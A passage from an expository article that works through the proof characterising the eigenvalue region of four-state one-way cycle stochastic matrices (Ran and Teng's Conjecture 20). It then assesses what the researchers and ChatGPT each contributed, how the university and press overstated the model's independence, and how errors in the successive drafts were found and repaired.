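The logarithm makes sense only if N is positive. It is, because U is below M and t(U) is therefore positive. Comparing this with the simplified form F(U) = log(sin M / sin(M − U)) gives another expression for N:

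N = |λ|³ sin(M − U) / sin M

So N shrinks to 0 as U approaches M, and the maximum of Ψ then grows without limit. This matches Lemma 2.

At the test point 0.1 + 0.5i, |λ|² = 0.26 and |λ|⁶ = 0.017576, while N = 0.004 − 0.03 − 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.124. The maximum is log(0.017576/0.124) ≈ −1.95. At 0.1 + 0.88i, |λ|⁶ ≈ 0.4826 and N ≈ 0.4386, so the maximum is about 0.096. Both maxima agree with the values computed from the angles.

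### The factorization

The maximum is at least 0 exactly when |λ|⁶ ≥ N. This inequality has degree six in a and b, and G has degree four, so the two do not look alike. An identity connects them:

|λ|⁶ − N = |λ − 1|² · G(a,b)

To check it, write r for |λ|² = a² + b² and replace b² by r − a² everywhere. The three ingredients become

|λ − 1|² = r + (1 − 2a)
G = r² − (1 − 2a)r + 4a²
N = (1 − 4a)r − 4a² + 8a³

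When we multiply the first two, the r² terms cancel, the coefficient of r is 4a² − (1 − 2a)² = 4a − 1, and the constant is 4a²(1 − 2a). The product is r³ + (4a − 1)r + 4a² − 8a³, which is r³ − N.

At λ = 0.1 + 0.5i, the left side is 0.017576 − 0.124 = −0.106424. On the right, |λ − 1|² = 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 and G = −0.1004, and their product is also −0.106424.

Since λ is not real, |λ − 1|² is positive and does not affect the sign. So in the tight regime, the maximum of Ψ is at least 0 exactly when G(a,b) ≥ 0. The optimization leads to Ran and Teng's curve because a chain with at most one waiting square attains the maximum.

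Verbeken and Ginis extend the identity to a ring of any size n by showing where the factor |λ − 1|² comes from. They start from the imaginary part of (λⁿ − 1) times the conjugate of (λⁿ⁻¹ − 1), which for n = 4 is b(|λ|⁶ − N). The first factor is divisible by λ − 1 and the second by its conjugate, so the product is divisible by |λ − 1|². Dividing the imaginary part by |λ − 1|² and b leaves a polynomial of degree 2n − 4, which is G when n = 4. For n = 3 the polynomial is (a + 1)² + b² − 1, which is zero on the circle of radius 1 around −1 that bounds the region for three states.

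### Why the tight regime needs a lemma

The identity holds for all a and b, but the formula for the maximum holds only in the tight regime. At 0.3 + 0.4i, for example, N = −0.194, so log(|λ|⁶/N) is undefined. Outside the tight regime, Ψ has no upper limit. Every point there with a ≥ 0 and a + b ≤ 1 is an eigenvalue of some 4-cycle matrix, whatever the sign of G.

A single such point with G < 0 would therefore refute the conjecture. Lemma 4 of the February paper rules this out by showing that if b > 0, 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 and G(a,b) ≤ 0, then 3m + M > 2π. Without this lemma, the proof would establish G ≥ 0 only for the eigenvalues in the tight regime.

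The lemma has little room to spare. On the line a = 0.1, the relevant numbers are as follows.

| b | 3m + M | G(0.1, b) | Largest Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 357.78° | 0.0025 | no upper limit |
| 0.2085 | 360.09° | 0.00008 | 0.61 |
| 0.21 | 360.48° | −0.00035 | −1.07 |
| 0.5 | 387° | −0.1004 | −1.95 |
| 0.88 | 386° | 0.0278 | 0.096 |

As b increases, the tight regime begins at b ≈ 0.2082, and G turns negative at b ≈ 0.2088. Between these values, the maximum of Ψ falls from infinity to 0. If G had turned negative first, the points in the gap would have been counterexamples. At the crossing, 3m + M exceeds 360° by only about 0.16°, and this margin shrinks to zero as the curve approaches the origin, so a plot could not establish which change comes first.

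For larger rings, the sign of the polynomial is not enough to decide whether a point is an eigenvalue. Under the criterion of Verbeken and Ginis for general n, a point is an eigenvalue of some n-state ring if an angle condition holds or if the polynomial is non-negative. For example, 0.06 + 0.17i is an eigenvalue of some five-state ring by this criterion, although the polynomial for n = 5 is negative there. The theorem for four states needs no angle condition because of Lemma 4.

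### Lemma 4

Verbeken and colleagues report that this lemma took a disproportionate share of their time, and that earlier drafts did not state several of its conditions on signs and ranges. The version below follows Vagenende and colleagues' published proof, with those conditions written out.

**The range of a.** Write s for b². Then G is a quadratic in s:

G = s² − (1 − 2a − 2a²)s + (a² + a)² + 2a²

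Its discriminant, which decides whether it has real roots, is

D = (1 − 6a)(1 + 2a)

If a is greater than 1/6, D is negative and G is positive for every s. So G ≤ 0 is possible only for a between 0 and 1/6, and s must then lie between the two roots. Only the lower bound matters here:

s ≥ s₋ = (1 − 2a − 2a² − √D) / 2

(The May paper concludes at this point that a < 1/6. That leaves out a = 1/6, where D = 0 and G is zero at b² = 11/36. The steps below cover this value without any change.)

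The rest of the argument divides by a, so the case a = 0 needs separate treatment. Here λ lies on the vertical axis, so m is 90°. M is greater than 90°, so 3m + M is greater than 360°.

**The angle m is above 60°.** Now let a be positive. We need b² > 3a², and since s is at least s₋, it is enough to show that s₋ > 3a². Rearranged, this is

1 − 2a − 8a² > √D

Squaring would remove the root, but it preserves an inequality only between non-negative numbers. For instance, −3 is less than 2, yet its square is larger. So the left side must be checked first. It decreases as a grows and equals 4/9 at a = 1/6, so it is positive on the whole range. The square of the left side minus D is then

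32a³ + 64a⁴ = 32a³(1 + 2a)

which is positive. Hence b² > 3a² and m > 60°.

**The tangent form.** Let φ be the angle between 0 and 90° with tan φ = b/(1 − a). Then M = 180° − φ, and 3m + M > 360° means the same as 3m − 180° > φ. Since m lies between 60° and 90°, the angle 3m − 180° also lies between 0 and 90°. The tangent increases on this range, and it does not change when we subtract 180°, so the condition becomes

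tan 3m > b / (1 − a)

The parts of λ³ give the left side as b(b² − 3a²) / (a(3b² − a²)). The quantities a, 1 − a and 3b² − a² are all positive, so we can cancel b and cross-multiply:

(1 − a)(b² − 3a²) > a(3b² − a²)

Collecting terms turns this into N > 0.

The bound m > 60° is essential here. At 0.9 + 0.05i, for example, N is about 0.48, but 3m + M is only about 163°. This can happen because the formula for N involves sin(M − U), which is also positive when U exceeds M by between 180° and 360°. The bound on m rules this out by keeping U below 180°.

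**Comparing the roots.** It remains to show that G ≤ 0 makes N positive. As a function of s,

N = (1 − 4a)s − a²(3 − 4a)

Since a is at most 1/6, the coefficient 1 − 4a is positive, so N increases with s and is zero only at

s₀ = a²(3 − 4a) / (1 − 4a)

We know that s ≥ s₋, so it is enough to prove s₋ > s₀. Multiplying by the positive number 2(1 − 4a) and rearranging gives

1 − 6a + 16a³ > (1 − 4a)√D

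Before squaring, both sides again need a sign check. On the left, 1 − 6a is at least 0 and 16a³ is positive. On the right, both factors are at least 0. The two squares are

left: 1 − 12a + 36a² + 32a³ − 192a⁴ + 256a⁶
right: 1 − 12a + 36a² + 32a³ − 192a⁴

They differ by exactly 256a⁶, which is positive. So N > 0, and the point is in the tight regime.

At a = 0.1, the difference between the squares is only 0.000256. The roots are s₋ ≈ 0.04359 and s₀ ≈ 0.04333, which correspond to the two values of b near 0.208 on the line above. An estimate that lost one per cent of s₋ would have failed.

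### A shorter route

The factorization can replace both squarings. It is an algebraic identity and does not depend on the tight regime, so there is nothing circular in using it here. Written the other way round, it says

N = |λ|⁶ − |λ − 1|² · G

If G ≤ 0, then N ≥ |λ|⁶ > 0, which is the conclusion of the root comparison. For 0 < a ≤ 1/6, N > 0 means that b² > a²(3 − 4a)/(1 − 4a). The right side is greater than 3a², because 3 − 4a > 3(1 − 4a). This also gives the bound m > 60°, and the tangent form then finishes the proof.

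Both VUB papers prove Lemma 4 before deriving the factorization, and neither uses this shortcut. The shortcut is a useful check on the longer calculation, and it explains why the remainder is so simple. At either root of the quadratic, G = 0 and N = r³. The difference between the two squares is four times the product of these two values of N. Because G = r² − (1 − 2a)r + 4a², the two values of r multiply to 4a², so the difference is 4(4a²)³ = 256a⁶.

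### G ≥ 0 for every non-real eigenvalue

Let λ = a + ib be a non-real eigenvalue of a 4-cycle matrix, with b > 0. By Lemma 1, Ψ is 0 at some quadruple in P.

- If 3m + M ≤ 2π, Lemma 4 excludes G ≤ 0, so G(a,b) > 0.
- If 3m + M > 2π, Ψ has a maximum, and this maximum is at least 0. So |λ|⁶ ≥ N, and the factorization gives G(a,b) ≥ 0.

G contains b only as b², so the result also holds for the conjugate eigenvalue. This result and the bounds on a and a + |b| together show that no non-real eigenvalue lies outside the region in the theorem.

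The strict inequalities in the Ran–Teng conjecture follow from the equality condition in Lemma 3. Suppose an eigenvalue lies on the curve G = 0. By Lemma 4 it is in the tight regime, and the maximum of Ψ there is 0. Only (U, m, m, m) and its rearrangements reach this maximum, so three of the four angles equal m and three of the self-loop weights are 0. In the conjecture all four weights are positive, so G is strictly positive. The real part is also strictly positive, because on the vertical axis the only quadruple in P has all four angles equal to m, which makes every weight 0.

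## Why every point of the region is an eigenvalue

So far the proof shows only where non-real eigenvalues cannot lie. To prove the converse, we must show that every non-real point with a ≥ 0, a + |b| ≤ 1 and G(a,|b|) ≥ 0 is an eigenvalue of some 4-cycle matrix. As before, it is enough to consider b > 0. The proof treats the two boundaries first because one of the arguments for the interior starts from the left boundary.

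### The right boundary: four equal weights

Let all four self-loop weights equal 1 − x, with 0 < x ≤ 1. The product equation is then

(λ − 1 + x)⁴ = x⁴

so λ − 1 + x is x times a fourth root of 1, and the roots i and −i give the pair 1 − x ± ix mentioned earlier. As x falls from 1 towards 0, the upper eigenvalue moves along the straight segment from i towards 1, which is the right boundary.

(Vagenende and colleagues also allow x = 0. All four weights would then be 1, which their own definition excludes. Nothing is lost, because 1 is an eigenvalue of every row-stochastic matrix.)

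### The left boundary: one self-loop

Now let one weight be α and the other three 0, so that the token can wait on only one square. The product equation becomes

λ³(λ − α) = 1 − α

Here α appears only to the first power, so we can solve for it:

α = (λ⁴ − 1) / (λ³ − 1)

The denominator is not zero, because λ³ = 1 would turn the equation above into λ = 1. For most complex numbers λ, the formula gives a non-real α, which cannot be a probability. To find out when α is real, multiply the top and bottom by the conjugate of λ³ − 1. The bottom becomes the positive number |λ³ − 1|². The top has the imaginary part b(|λ|⁶ − N), and the factorization from the previous section turns this into b|λ − 1|²·G(a,b). So

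imaginary part of α = b |λ − 1|² G(a,b) / |λ³ − 1|²

and α is real exactly when G(a,b) = 0.

A real α could still lie outside the range from 0 to 1. The curve G = 0 continues past both i and 0 into the left half of the plane. The point −0.228 + 1.115i lies on it with α = −1, and −0.420 + 0.606i lies on it with α = 2. Neither point is an eigenvalue of a 4-cycle matrix. Verbeken and Ginis warn in their paper on longer rings that the bound on α needs its own argument.

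Versions A and B, the first two of the four drafts that Verbeken and colleagues print, contain such an argument. By Lemma 4, any point on the curve with 0 ≤ a < 1 and b > 0 is in the tight regime. Since G = 0, the maximum of Ψ there is 0. The quadruple (U, m, m, m) reaches this maximum, so Lemma 1 converts it into the weights of a 4-cycle matrix. Three of the weights are 0, and the fourth is at least 0 and less than 1. This fourth weight satisfies the equation above, so it is the α of the formula.

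Versions C and D and the May paper omit this step and rely on continuity. At α = 0 the equation is λ⁴ = 1, whose solution in the upper half-plane is i. As α approaches 1, the equation approaches λ³(λ − 1) = 0, and the non-real solutions tend to 0. As α goes from 0 to 1, the eigenvalue in the upper half-plane therefore moves continuously along the curve from i to 0. This covers the whole left boundary if the curve has no side branch or separate piece there.

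Polar coordinates settle that. Write ρ for |λ|, so that a = ρ cos m. Then

G = ρ²(ρ² + 2ρ cos m + 4cos²m − 1)

For angles m of 60° or less, the bracket is positive for every positive ρ. For each angle above 60° and up to 90°, it is zero at exactly one positive ρ:

|λ| = √(1 − 3cos²m) − cos m

So the curve has one point at each of these angles, and the moving eigenvalue passes through every one of them as its angle falls from 90° towards 60°. The formula also gives the limit on damping directly. The point 0.1 + 0.5i has an angle of 78.7° and a length of 0.510, but an eigenvalue at that angle must have a length of at least 0.744.

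At the curve's rightmost point, where a = 1/6, α is exactly 5/6.

### How the two families arise from Ψ

The two families come from the minimum of Ψ, where all four angles are equal, and its maximum, where the angles are (U, m, m, m). The minimum is 0 on the right boundary, and the maximum is 0 on the left boundary.

A point on the right boundary is therefore an eigenvalue of exactly one matrix, and on the left boundary the only choice is which square has the self-loop. At an interior point, 0 lies strictly between the smallest and largest values of Ψ, and many matrices have the same eigenvalue. Four weights have to satisfy two real equations, which usually leaves two weights free.

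### The interior, by continuity

All four drafts handle the interior in the same way. For a point with b > 0, a ≥ 0, a + b < 1 and G(a,b) > 0, Ψ is smallest at four right angles, where it is negative because a + b < 1. In the tight regime, its largest value is positive because G(a,b) > 0, and outside that regime Ψ is unbounded above. Since Ψ is continuous and P is connected, Ψ equals 0 somewhere on P, and Lemma 1 then gives a matrix with this point as an eigenvalue.

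Version D makes the last step more concrete. It follows Ψ along the straight segment in P from the four right angles to a quadruple where Ψ is positive. Ψ is negative at the start, so by the intermediate value theorem it is 0 somewhere on the segment. The draft calls this "constructive existence", which overstates it, because the theorem guarantees the point without giving a formula for it.

### The interior, by a ray from 1

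The May paper replaces this argument with a geometric one. (Its summary of the proof still describes the older version.) Suppose that A is a 4-cycle matrix with an eigenvalue μ and eigenvector v, and let l be a number with 0 < l ≤ 1. Mix A with the identity matrix I:

((1 − l)I + lA)v = ((1 − l) + lμ)v

The mixture is again a 4-cycle matrix. Mixing multiplies each probability of moving on by l, so a weight αₖ becomes 1 − l(1 − αₖ), which is still at least 0 and below 1. As l varies, the new eigenvalue takes every value on the segment from 1 to μ except 1 itself. Since 1 is always an eigenvalue too, the region is star-shaped about 1. It is not star-shaped about 0, because i is an eigenvalue of a 4-cycle matrix but i/2 is not.

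After mixing, the arrow from the new weight to the new eigenvalue is l times the old arrow from αₖ to μ, so it points in the same direction. All four angles and M stay the same. Only m falls, which widens the range of allowed angles.

To show that an interior point λ is an eigenvalue, Vagenende and colleagues draw the ray from 1 through λ until it meets the left boundary at a point μ. Some matrix with one self-loop has the eigenvalue μ, and a suitable weighted average of that matrix and the identity has the eigenvalue λ.

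They assert without proof that the ray meets the left boundary, but the missing step is short. First, a is positive, because G is negative on the vertical axis between 0 and i. Extend the ray beyond λ until it reaches that axis, at the height

h = b / (1 − a)

Since a + b < 1, h is less than 1, so G is negative there. But G is positive at λ, so it must be 0 at some point μ between λ and the axis. This μ has a positive real part and lies below the segment from 1 to i, so it is on the left boundary.

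### A matrix for 0.3 + 0.4i

For λ = 0.3 + 0.4i, the points on the ray satisfy b = (4/7)(1 − a), and the ray would reach the vertical axis at a height of about 0.571. Along it, G is about −0.0006 at a = 0.163 and 0.0012 at a = 0.164. A finer search puts the crossing at

μ ≈ 0.1633 + 0.4781i

The formula for α now needs two powers of μ. They give μ⁴ − 1 ≈ −0.984 − 0.063i and μ³ − 1 ≈ −1.108 − 0.071i, whose ratio is real up to rounding:

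α ≈ 0.888

The distance from 1 to λ is l ≈ 0.8367 times the distance from 1 to μ. So the three weights of 0 become 1 − l ≈ 0.163, and the weight of 0.888 becomes 1 − 0.8367 × 0.112 ≈ 0.906. (It is a coincidence that 1 − l and the real part of μ agree to three decimals.) The matrix is

```
| 0.906   0.094   0       0     |
| 0       0.163   0.837   0     |
| 0       0       0.163   0.837 |
| 0.837   0       0       0.163 |
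```

These are the weights that served as the example for Lemma 1. To check them in the product equation, the left side is

(0.137 + 0.4i)³ × (−0.606 + 0.4i) ≈ (−0.0630 − 0.0416i) × (−0.606 + 0.4i) ≈ 0.0549

and the imaginary part vanishes up to rounding. The right side is 0.837³ × 0.0937 ≈ 0.0549. The diagonal entries add up to about 1.396, which must also be the sum of the four eigenvalues, so the remaining eigenvalue is about −0.204.

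Other matrices also have the eigenvalue 0.3 + 0.4i. One has the weights 0, 0.232, 0.232 and 0.900, so the token never stays on its first square.

The same construction works near the cusp. For 0.1 + 0.88i, the ray from 1 meets the curve at about 0.074 + 0.905i, where α ≈ 0.301. This gives one weight of about 0.320 and three of about 0.028. The construction fails for 0.1 + 0.5i, which lies outside the region. The ray meets the curve at about 0.162 + 0.465i, before reaching the point, and mixing can only move an eigenvalue towards 1.

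### Comparing the two arguments

The older continuity argument proves that a matrix exists and needs only the range of Ψ. The ray argument needs the left boundary first, but it builds the matrix. It also shows that three of the four weights can always be equal, which the continuity argument does not. Verbeken and Ginis use the ray method to build their matrices for rings of other sizes.

The two arguments arrive at the same matrix if Version D's segment ends at (U, m, m, m), or at the quadruple from Lemma 2 when Ψ has no upper limit. Every quadruple on such a segment has three equal angles of at most 90°. Ψ is strictly convex along the segment and has its minimum at the start, so it crosses 0 only once. The matrix from the ray also has three equal angles below 90°, because mixing does not change the angles. For 0.3 + 0.4i, following the segment numerically gives the weights above. The ray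 adds a polynomial equation for the crossing point and a closed formula for α.

### The strict form of Conjecture 20

The previous section showed that G and a are strictly positive when all four weights are positive. Together with a + |b| ≤ 1, these inequalities are Conjecture 20 as Ran and Teng stated it.

The mixing construction gives the converse for positive weights. If a non-real point of R has a + |b| < 1, then it or its conjugate lies strictly between 1 and the left boundary. So l < 1, and all four weights are at least 1 − l > 0. If a + |b| = 1, all four weights equal a, which is also positive. Every non-real point of R is therefore an eigenvalue of a matrix of the kind in the conjecture, so no smaller region would be correct.

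## What the researchers supplied, what ChatGPT supplied, and what was new

Along with their account of the proof, Verbeken and colleagues published links to seven ChatGPT conversations and the text of four successive drafts from which the proof developed. For most parts of the proof, this record shows who contributed what. It is least detailed at the beginning, where the main idea first appeared.

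### From casual testing to a record

The work began informally, when the researchers tried ChatGPT-5.1 (Thinking) on problems from their own field, including Conjecture 20. They started keeping records only when the model's approach looked workable, so the earliest conversations are missing. Transcripts 1 and 2 replace them with reruns, for which the researchers reconstructed their opening prompts and used the newer ChatGPT-5.2 (Thinking). Transcripts 3 to 7 are original conversations, all with version 5.2.

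The two reruns are weaker evidence than the other five transcripts. They show how version 5.2 responded to reconstructed prompts, and version 5.1 may have responded differently to the originals. By the time of the reruns, the researchers may also have known which approach would work. The identifiers in the links appear to begin with a time stamp. If so, the links to Transcripts 3 to 7 date from 29 January 2026 and the links to the reruns from 17 February, four days before the paper appeared. These dates are consistent with the reruns coming last but do not prove it, because a link can be created long after its conversation.

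| Transcript | Contents | Related draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (rerun) | the theorem to prove, a roadmap for the proof, algebra checks in Python | – |
| 2 (rerun) | a "hypercritical" review, which found a gap in the majorization step | – |
| 3 | a review of the first full proof attempt | Version A |
| 4 | the first essentially complete proof | Version C |
| 5 | a review of Lemma 4 and the factorization | Version D |
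| 6 | an independent review in a fresh session | Version B |
| 7 | a rewrite in numbered steps | Version D |

By this description, none of the seven transcripts is the conversation that produced Version A. Transcript 1 gives an outline, and Transcript 3 starts from a full proof ready for review. Lemmas 2 to 4 were first written down between those two points, in work that is undocumented.

Version A has almost the whole structure of the final proof, in nine steps. Version B repeats it nearly word for word. Version C has thirteen steps and spells out the early ones, including the second derivative of F, but its proof of Lemma 4 is shorter than Version A's and asserts the two root comparisons without proving them. Version D writes out both comparisons in full but shortens the calculation of the second derivative, with the remark "as in the user's draft".

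That remark is left over from the chat, where one of the researchers had pasted in a draft for ChatGPT to rewrite. The draft was evidently Version C, because Version D also refers to formula 11.25, and only Version C has a formula with that number. So the four drafts mostly record how the researchers and the model checked and expanded a proof whose outline was already fixed, and contain little about how anyone found the argument.

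### What the researchers put in

The researchers knew this kind of problem well. A year earlier, in *Eigenvalue regions and realising monotone stochastic matrices*, Vagenende, Verbeken and Guerry (2025) had studied the same question for another restricted class, monotone matrices, in which a higher current state makes higher next states more likely.

The researchers gave ChatGPT Ran and Teng's paper and a theorem to prove. The theorem went further than the conjecture because it described the region completely. The researchers had noticed that Karpelevich's theorem already gave the right-hand boundary and that 4-cycle matrices reach it, so Ran and Teng's curve would supply the missing side.

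The theorem in the prompt differs from the published one only in minor edge cases, such as allowing self-loop weights of 1. ChatGPT therefore had to prove a statement that was already correct, without first having to work out what was true, which is often a large part of a research problem.

The prompt contained a further hint. Its theorem named a family of matrices for each boundary, with four equal weights on the right and a single self-loop on the left. These families correspond to the minimum and the maximum of Ψ, so the prompt already showed where the extremes were. ChatGPT still had to identify Ψ as the quantity to minimize and maximize, and prove that these were its extremes, but the search was much narrower than it would have been with the conjecture alone.

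The observation about the right boundary mattered for stating the theorem, but the proof does not use it. The researchers describe ChatGPT's roadmap as a plan for "the remaining constraints", yet all four drafts also prove the right boundary from scratch.

### Dmitriev and Dynkin's method

The other major input was a method from 1946. Before Karpelevich's general theorem, Dmitriev and Dynkin had found the unrestricted regions K₂, K₃, K₄ and K₅, where the subscript is the size of the matrix. Verbeken and colleagues call their approach the trigonometric method and summarize it in three steps:

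1. Combine the equations for an eigenvector into one equation between products.
2. Replace the unknowns in it by angles, which turns the question into an optimization problem.
3. Use convexity and majorization to find the boundary.

For the first step, the entries v₁, …, v₄ of the eigenvector can be pictured as four points in the complex plane. Each row of Av = λv makes λvₖ a weighted average of these points. In a general matrix, all four points can contribute to each average, and multiplying the row equations together doesn't help because the entries do not cancel.

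In a 4-cycle matrix, only vₖ and the next entry contribute, so the entries cancel. The prescribed zeros therefore make the method easier to apply. They also make it stronger, because the product equation holds for every matrix in the family and can settle the interior of the region as well as the boundary. Vagenende and colleagues describe the resulting proof as "particularly transparent".

Dmitriev and Dynkin's method was not prominent. The English translation that the researchers cite is an appendix to Joanne Swift's 1972 master's thesis at McGill University. It therefore matters who thought of using the method here, but the February paper is unclear about this. In one passage, Verbeken and colleagues write that they gave ChatGPT the theorem, steered it towards the method and asked for a strategy. In the next, they write that ChatGPT first proposed a trigonometric roadmap, and that they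 followed it with a prompt that "drew on our knowledge of the classical literature". In their introduction, they credit the model with the approach that made them take the project seriously. They leave the pointer to the method out of their list of human contributions, and they include the trigonometric reduction in ChatGPT's list.

These passages can be reconciled in at least two ways. The researchers may have named the method from the start, in which case ChatGPT worked out how to apply it. Or the method may have come up in the missing conversations with version 5.1, and the researchers recognized where it came from and wrote it into the later prompts. In the second case, ChatGPT would have contributed considerably more. The first is probably the safer assumption, since the statement supporting it is more explicit, but only the missing conversations could show what happened.

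### What ChatGPT put in

The three steps above leave out which function to sum over the angles, whether it is convex, and how its extremes relate to the polynomial G. According to Verbeken and colleagues, the roadmap in Transcript 1 contained the substitution u = Arg(z + t), the convex function F, and the plan to use Jensen's inequality at one end and Karamata's at the other. These ideas are the core of the proof. The Karamata step had a serious gap, which ChatGPT pointed out in Transcript 2 when the researchers asked for a harsh review.

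The factorization |λ|⁶ − N = |λ − 1|²·G is harder to attribute. The February paper describes it in one place as produced by ChatGPT after some manipulation, citing Transcript 5, and elsewhere as confirmed by ChatGPT. "Confirmed" is probably the right word for that conversation, because Version A already contains the identity and Transcript 5 reviews a later, longer text of Lemma 4. The identity must have first appeared earlier, in a conversation outside the record or in someone's own calculation. It was not difficult to find, since a computer algebra system factors the difference immediately once the inequality |λ|⁶ ≥ N is written down.

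ChatGPT also rewrote the proof in the style of Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who recommended in 1995 that mathematicians break proofs into numbered steps and state what each step depends on. The rewrite became Version D. For Lemma 4, the researchers wrote the expanded version themselves and used ChatGPT to look for errors in it.

The rest of the human work was mainly direction and correction. Verbeken built the proof together with the model, according to the paper's author contribution statement. The researchers decided what to ask, used separate sessions to work on the same difficulty, and accepted only the repairs they could check. In their discussion, they also credit the model with the characterization theorem, but this must be a slip, because they included the theorem in their prompt and list it among their own contributions.

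The ray argument for the interior points in the published proof first appears in the May paper, and its origin is undocumented. Vagenende and colleagues disclose "partial assistance" from a language model for the proof as a whole but do not specify which parts it helped with. A human source is plausible because the idea was available in Ran and Teng's slides.

### What was new in the mathematics

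The theorem and its proof were new, but the proof used an established method. Verbeken and colleagues list this first among their limitations, writing that the strategy "stayed within a classical Dmitriev–Dynkin/Jensen–Karamata template", which the model assembled and adapted.

The adaptation applied a method for unrestricted matrices to a family with prescribed zeros. It also recovered Ran and Teng's curve as the set of points where the maximum of Ψ is 0. Ran and Teng had found the curve from a single family of matrices. The proof derives it from an optimization that does not use G until the last step, so a researcher who had never seen the conjecture could have found the boundary this way.

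Later work supports this by showing that the approach extends beyond a single polynomial. Verbeken and Ginis applied it to one-way rings of every size from three states up, including sizes for which Ran and Teng had proposed no curve. The upper boundary is always a chain from 1 to 0 in which straight segments alternate with curved arcs. As with four states, the segments come from matrices with equal weights and the arcs from matrices with one self-loop. With five states, there are two of each. In the general proof, each possible sum of the angles has its own region, and the proof must determine which parts of the regions' edges are not covered by other regions. Verbeken and Ginis call the four-state theorem the "conceptual precursor" of their result.

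Part of the idea also appeared elsewhere in May 2026, the month of the self-contained VUB proof. Kolchinsky, Ohga and Ito (2026) proved bounds on the eigenvalues of continuous-time Markov chains in *Cycle affinity and winding localize eigenvalues of Markov generators*. The generator of a chain is a table of the rates at which it moves from state to state. An eigenvalue −d + iω describes an oscillation with frequency ω that decays at rate d.

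Their bounds depend on the affinity of a cycle, which measures how strongly the rates favour one direction around it over the other, and on the winding number, which counts how many full turns the eigenvector makes along the cycle. The winding number ranges from 1 to the largest whole number below half the cycle's length. For four states, the winding number can only be 1, which matches the condition that the four angles add up to one full turn.

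Verbeken and Ginis point out that, for a chain with a single cycle, the proof by Kolchinsky, Ohga and Ito also applies Jensen's inequality to a convex logarithmic function of the turning angles. This is close to the argument for the right boundary. However, Kolchinsky, Ohga and Ito allow moves in both directions and obtain bounds, while the VUB papers allow moves in only one direction and obtain the exact region, which also requires the largest value of the sum.

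Restricting a chain to one direction can raise the maximum rate it needs. Suppose a continuous-time ring of three stages must have the eigenvalues −1 ± i/2, and the chain can't leave any stage at a rate above c. Verbeken and Ginis show that a one-way ring needs c to be at least 5/6, whereas 2/3 is enough if the chain can also move backwards. The larger number comes from the circle of radius 1 around −1 that bounds the one-way region for three states. Dividing an eigenvalue by c and adding 1 gives an eigenvalue of a row-stochastic matrix. For c = 5/6, −1 + i/2 becomes −0.2 + 0.6i, which lies on this circle.

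The overlap with Kolchinsky, Ohga and Ito suggests that adding up angles and applying Jensen's inequality is a fairly natural idea for people who work on such chains. This makes the strategy seem somewhat less original, but nobody had proved the theorem before.

### "Independently" and "creativity"

In its announcement, the university (VUB) described the result more strongly than the paper did. It stated that ChatGPT-5.2 "could independently solve a mathematical problem" and had largely developed the structure of the proof "with minimal human intervention". (The English text uses "evidence" instead of "proof", presumably because the Dutch word *bewijs* can mean either.) VUB also called human experts essential for checking correctness and completing the argument.

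The word "independently" does not fit the record. The researchers supplied the exact theorem and the matrices on both boundaries, and by their own account they steered the model towards the method. They also found or confirmed the errors and decided how to repair them. The phrase about the structure is easier to defend, because the final draft kept nearly all of Version A's structure. But that structure followed a known method for a known target, and the record does not include the conversation in which it became a full proof.

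The press coverage kept the stronger wording. SciTechDaily reported that the model had solved the problem "on its own", though its article also mentions the human checking. Neither text explains the conjecture, which concerns the eigenvalues that a family of matrices can have. It belongs to matrix theory, and Vagenende and colleagues classify their paper under eigenvalues and stochastic matrices. The web address of the SciTechDaily article places it in geometry, which is understandable because the answer is a region and angles are central to the proof.

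In the VUB announcement, Ginis said that many people think the creativity of systems like ChatGPT is "fundamentally limited to reformulations of their training data", and that he was glad to help dispel this misconception. Whether this case dispels it depends on what "reformulation" means. If it means repeating or paraphrasing existing proofs, Ginis has a good point, because no proof of the conjecture was known and fitting the method to the ring took several steps that Dmitriev and Dynkin's work does not provide ready-made.

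A sceptic could instead mean that a language model can recombine known methods but cannot invent a new one. This case is no evidence against that view, because it required no new method. It is also little evidence for it, because the researchers gave ChatGPT a problem that an old method was sufficient to solve, and they acknowledge that they did not test problems without such a structure. Much published mathematics also adapts a known method to a new case, and journals accept it as original work.

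The same group has used AI in a similar role to study the 3×3 monotone matrices. In their conference talk *Spectrally Complete Subsets and Eigenvalue Regions of classes of Stochastic Matrices*, Verbeken and Ginis (2026) describe how AI helped identify the extremal families and the inequalities needed to support them. Rigorous verification came afterwards.

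## The errors in the drafts and how they were repaired

Verbeken and colleagues spent most of their own time on checking. Their description of the errors they met does not always match the drafts. Readers can check much of it themselves because the paper prints all four.

Each error affected a step of the argument that could be replaced with a correct one, and none made the theorem false. Some repairs introduced new steps that had to be checked, and a few minor errors remain in the published proof.

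### Generate, referee, repair

The researchers settled into a loop in which ChatGPT generated a proof or part of one, they asked for a referee-style review, and they repaired only the steps that drew objections. They tried to turn every vague objection into a specific task, such as giving the range of an angle or showing that a quantity is positive before squaring it.

When a gap in the proof was hard to close, the researchers asked several ChatGPT sessions to fill it and treated the answers as competing repairs. They accepted a repair if they could check it themselves or if separate sessions arrived at it. They rejected repairs that hid a division into cases or condensed the algebra too much to follow. Agreement between sessions is rather weak evidence, since all the sessions used the same model and could make the same mistakes.

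At checkpoints, the researchers pasted the current draft into a fresh session and asked for a list of gaps. This worked well at first, but once the major gaps were closed, further "hypercritical" reviews produced mostly style comments and some false alarms, so the researchers stopped requesting them.

A new draft could fix one step and break another, for example by changing the notation or dropping a sign condition. The researchers therefore kept each version and, after every patch, rechecked the later steps that depended on it.

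### The gap in the majorization step

In Transcript 2, a hypercritical review of the proof strategy found what Verbeken and colleagues call a fatal gap in the "constrained Karamata/majorization step". They do not describe the gap further, but "constrained" seems to refer to the limits on the angles.

The quadruple (U, m, m, m) gives the maximum only if U is below M. For 0.3 + 0.4i, U = 360° − 3m is about 200.6° and M is about 150.3°, so F is undefined at U and the supposed maximum does not exist.

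To close this gap, the proof must treat the case U ≥ M separately, and this requires Lemmas 2 and 4. Both lemmas later needed repairs.

Version A already has the two cases, so the researchers and the model had presumably dealt with the gap by then. Transcript 2 is a rerun, so it cannot show who first noticed the gap.

Versions A to C also have a smaller omission in the same step. They show that the largest angle is at most U, then assert without proof that (U, m, m, m) majorizes every other quadruple. Majorization requires comparing all the running totals, and Version D checks the remaining ones.

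### Angles from the arctangent

Each factor z + t is an arrow with horizontal part a − 1 + t and height b. An obvious formula for its angle is

u = arctan( b / (a − 1 + t) )

But the arctangent returns only angles between −90° and 90°. It depends on the ratio of the arrow's height to its horizontal part, and two arrows pointing in opposite directions have the same ratio. When the self-loop weight is above a, the arrow points left and the formula gives an angle 180° too small.

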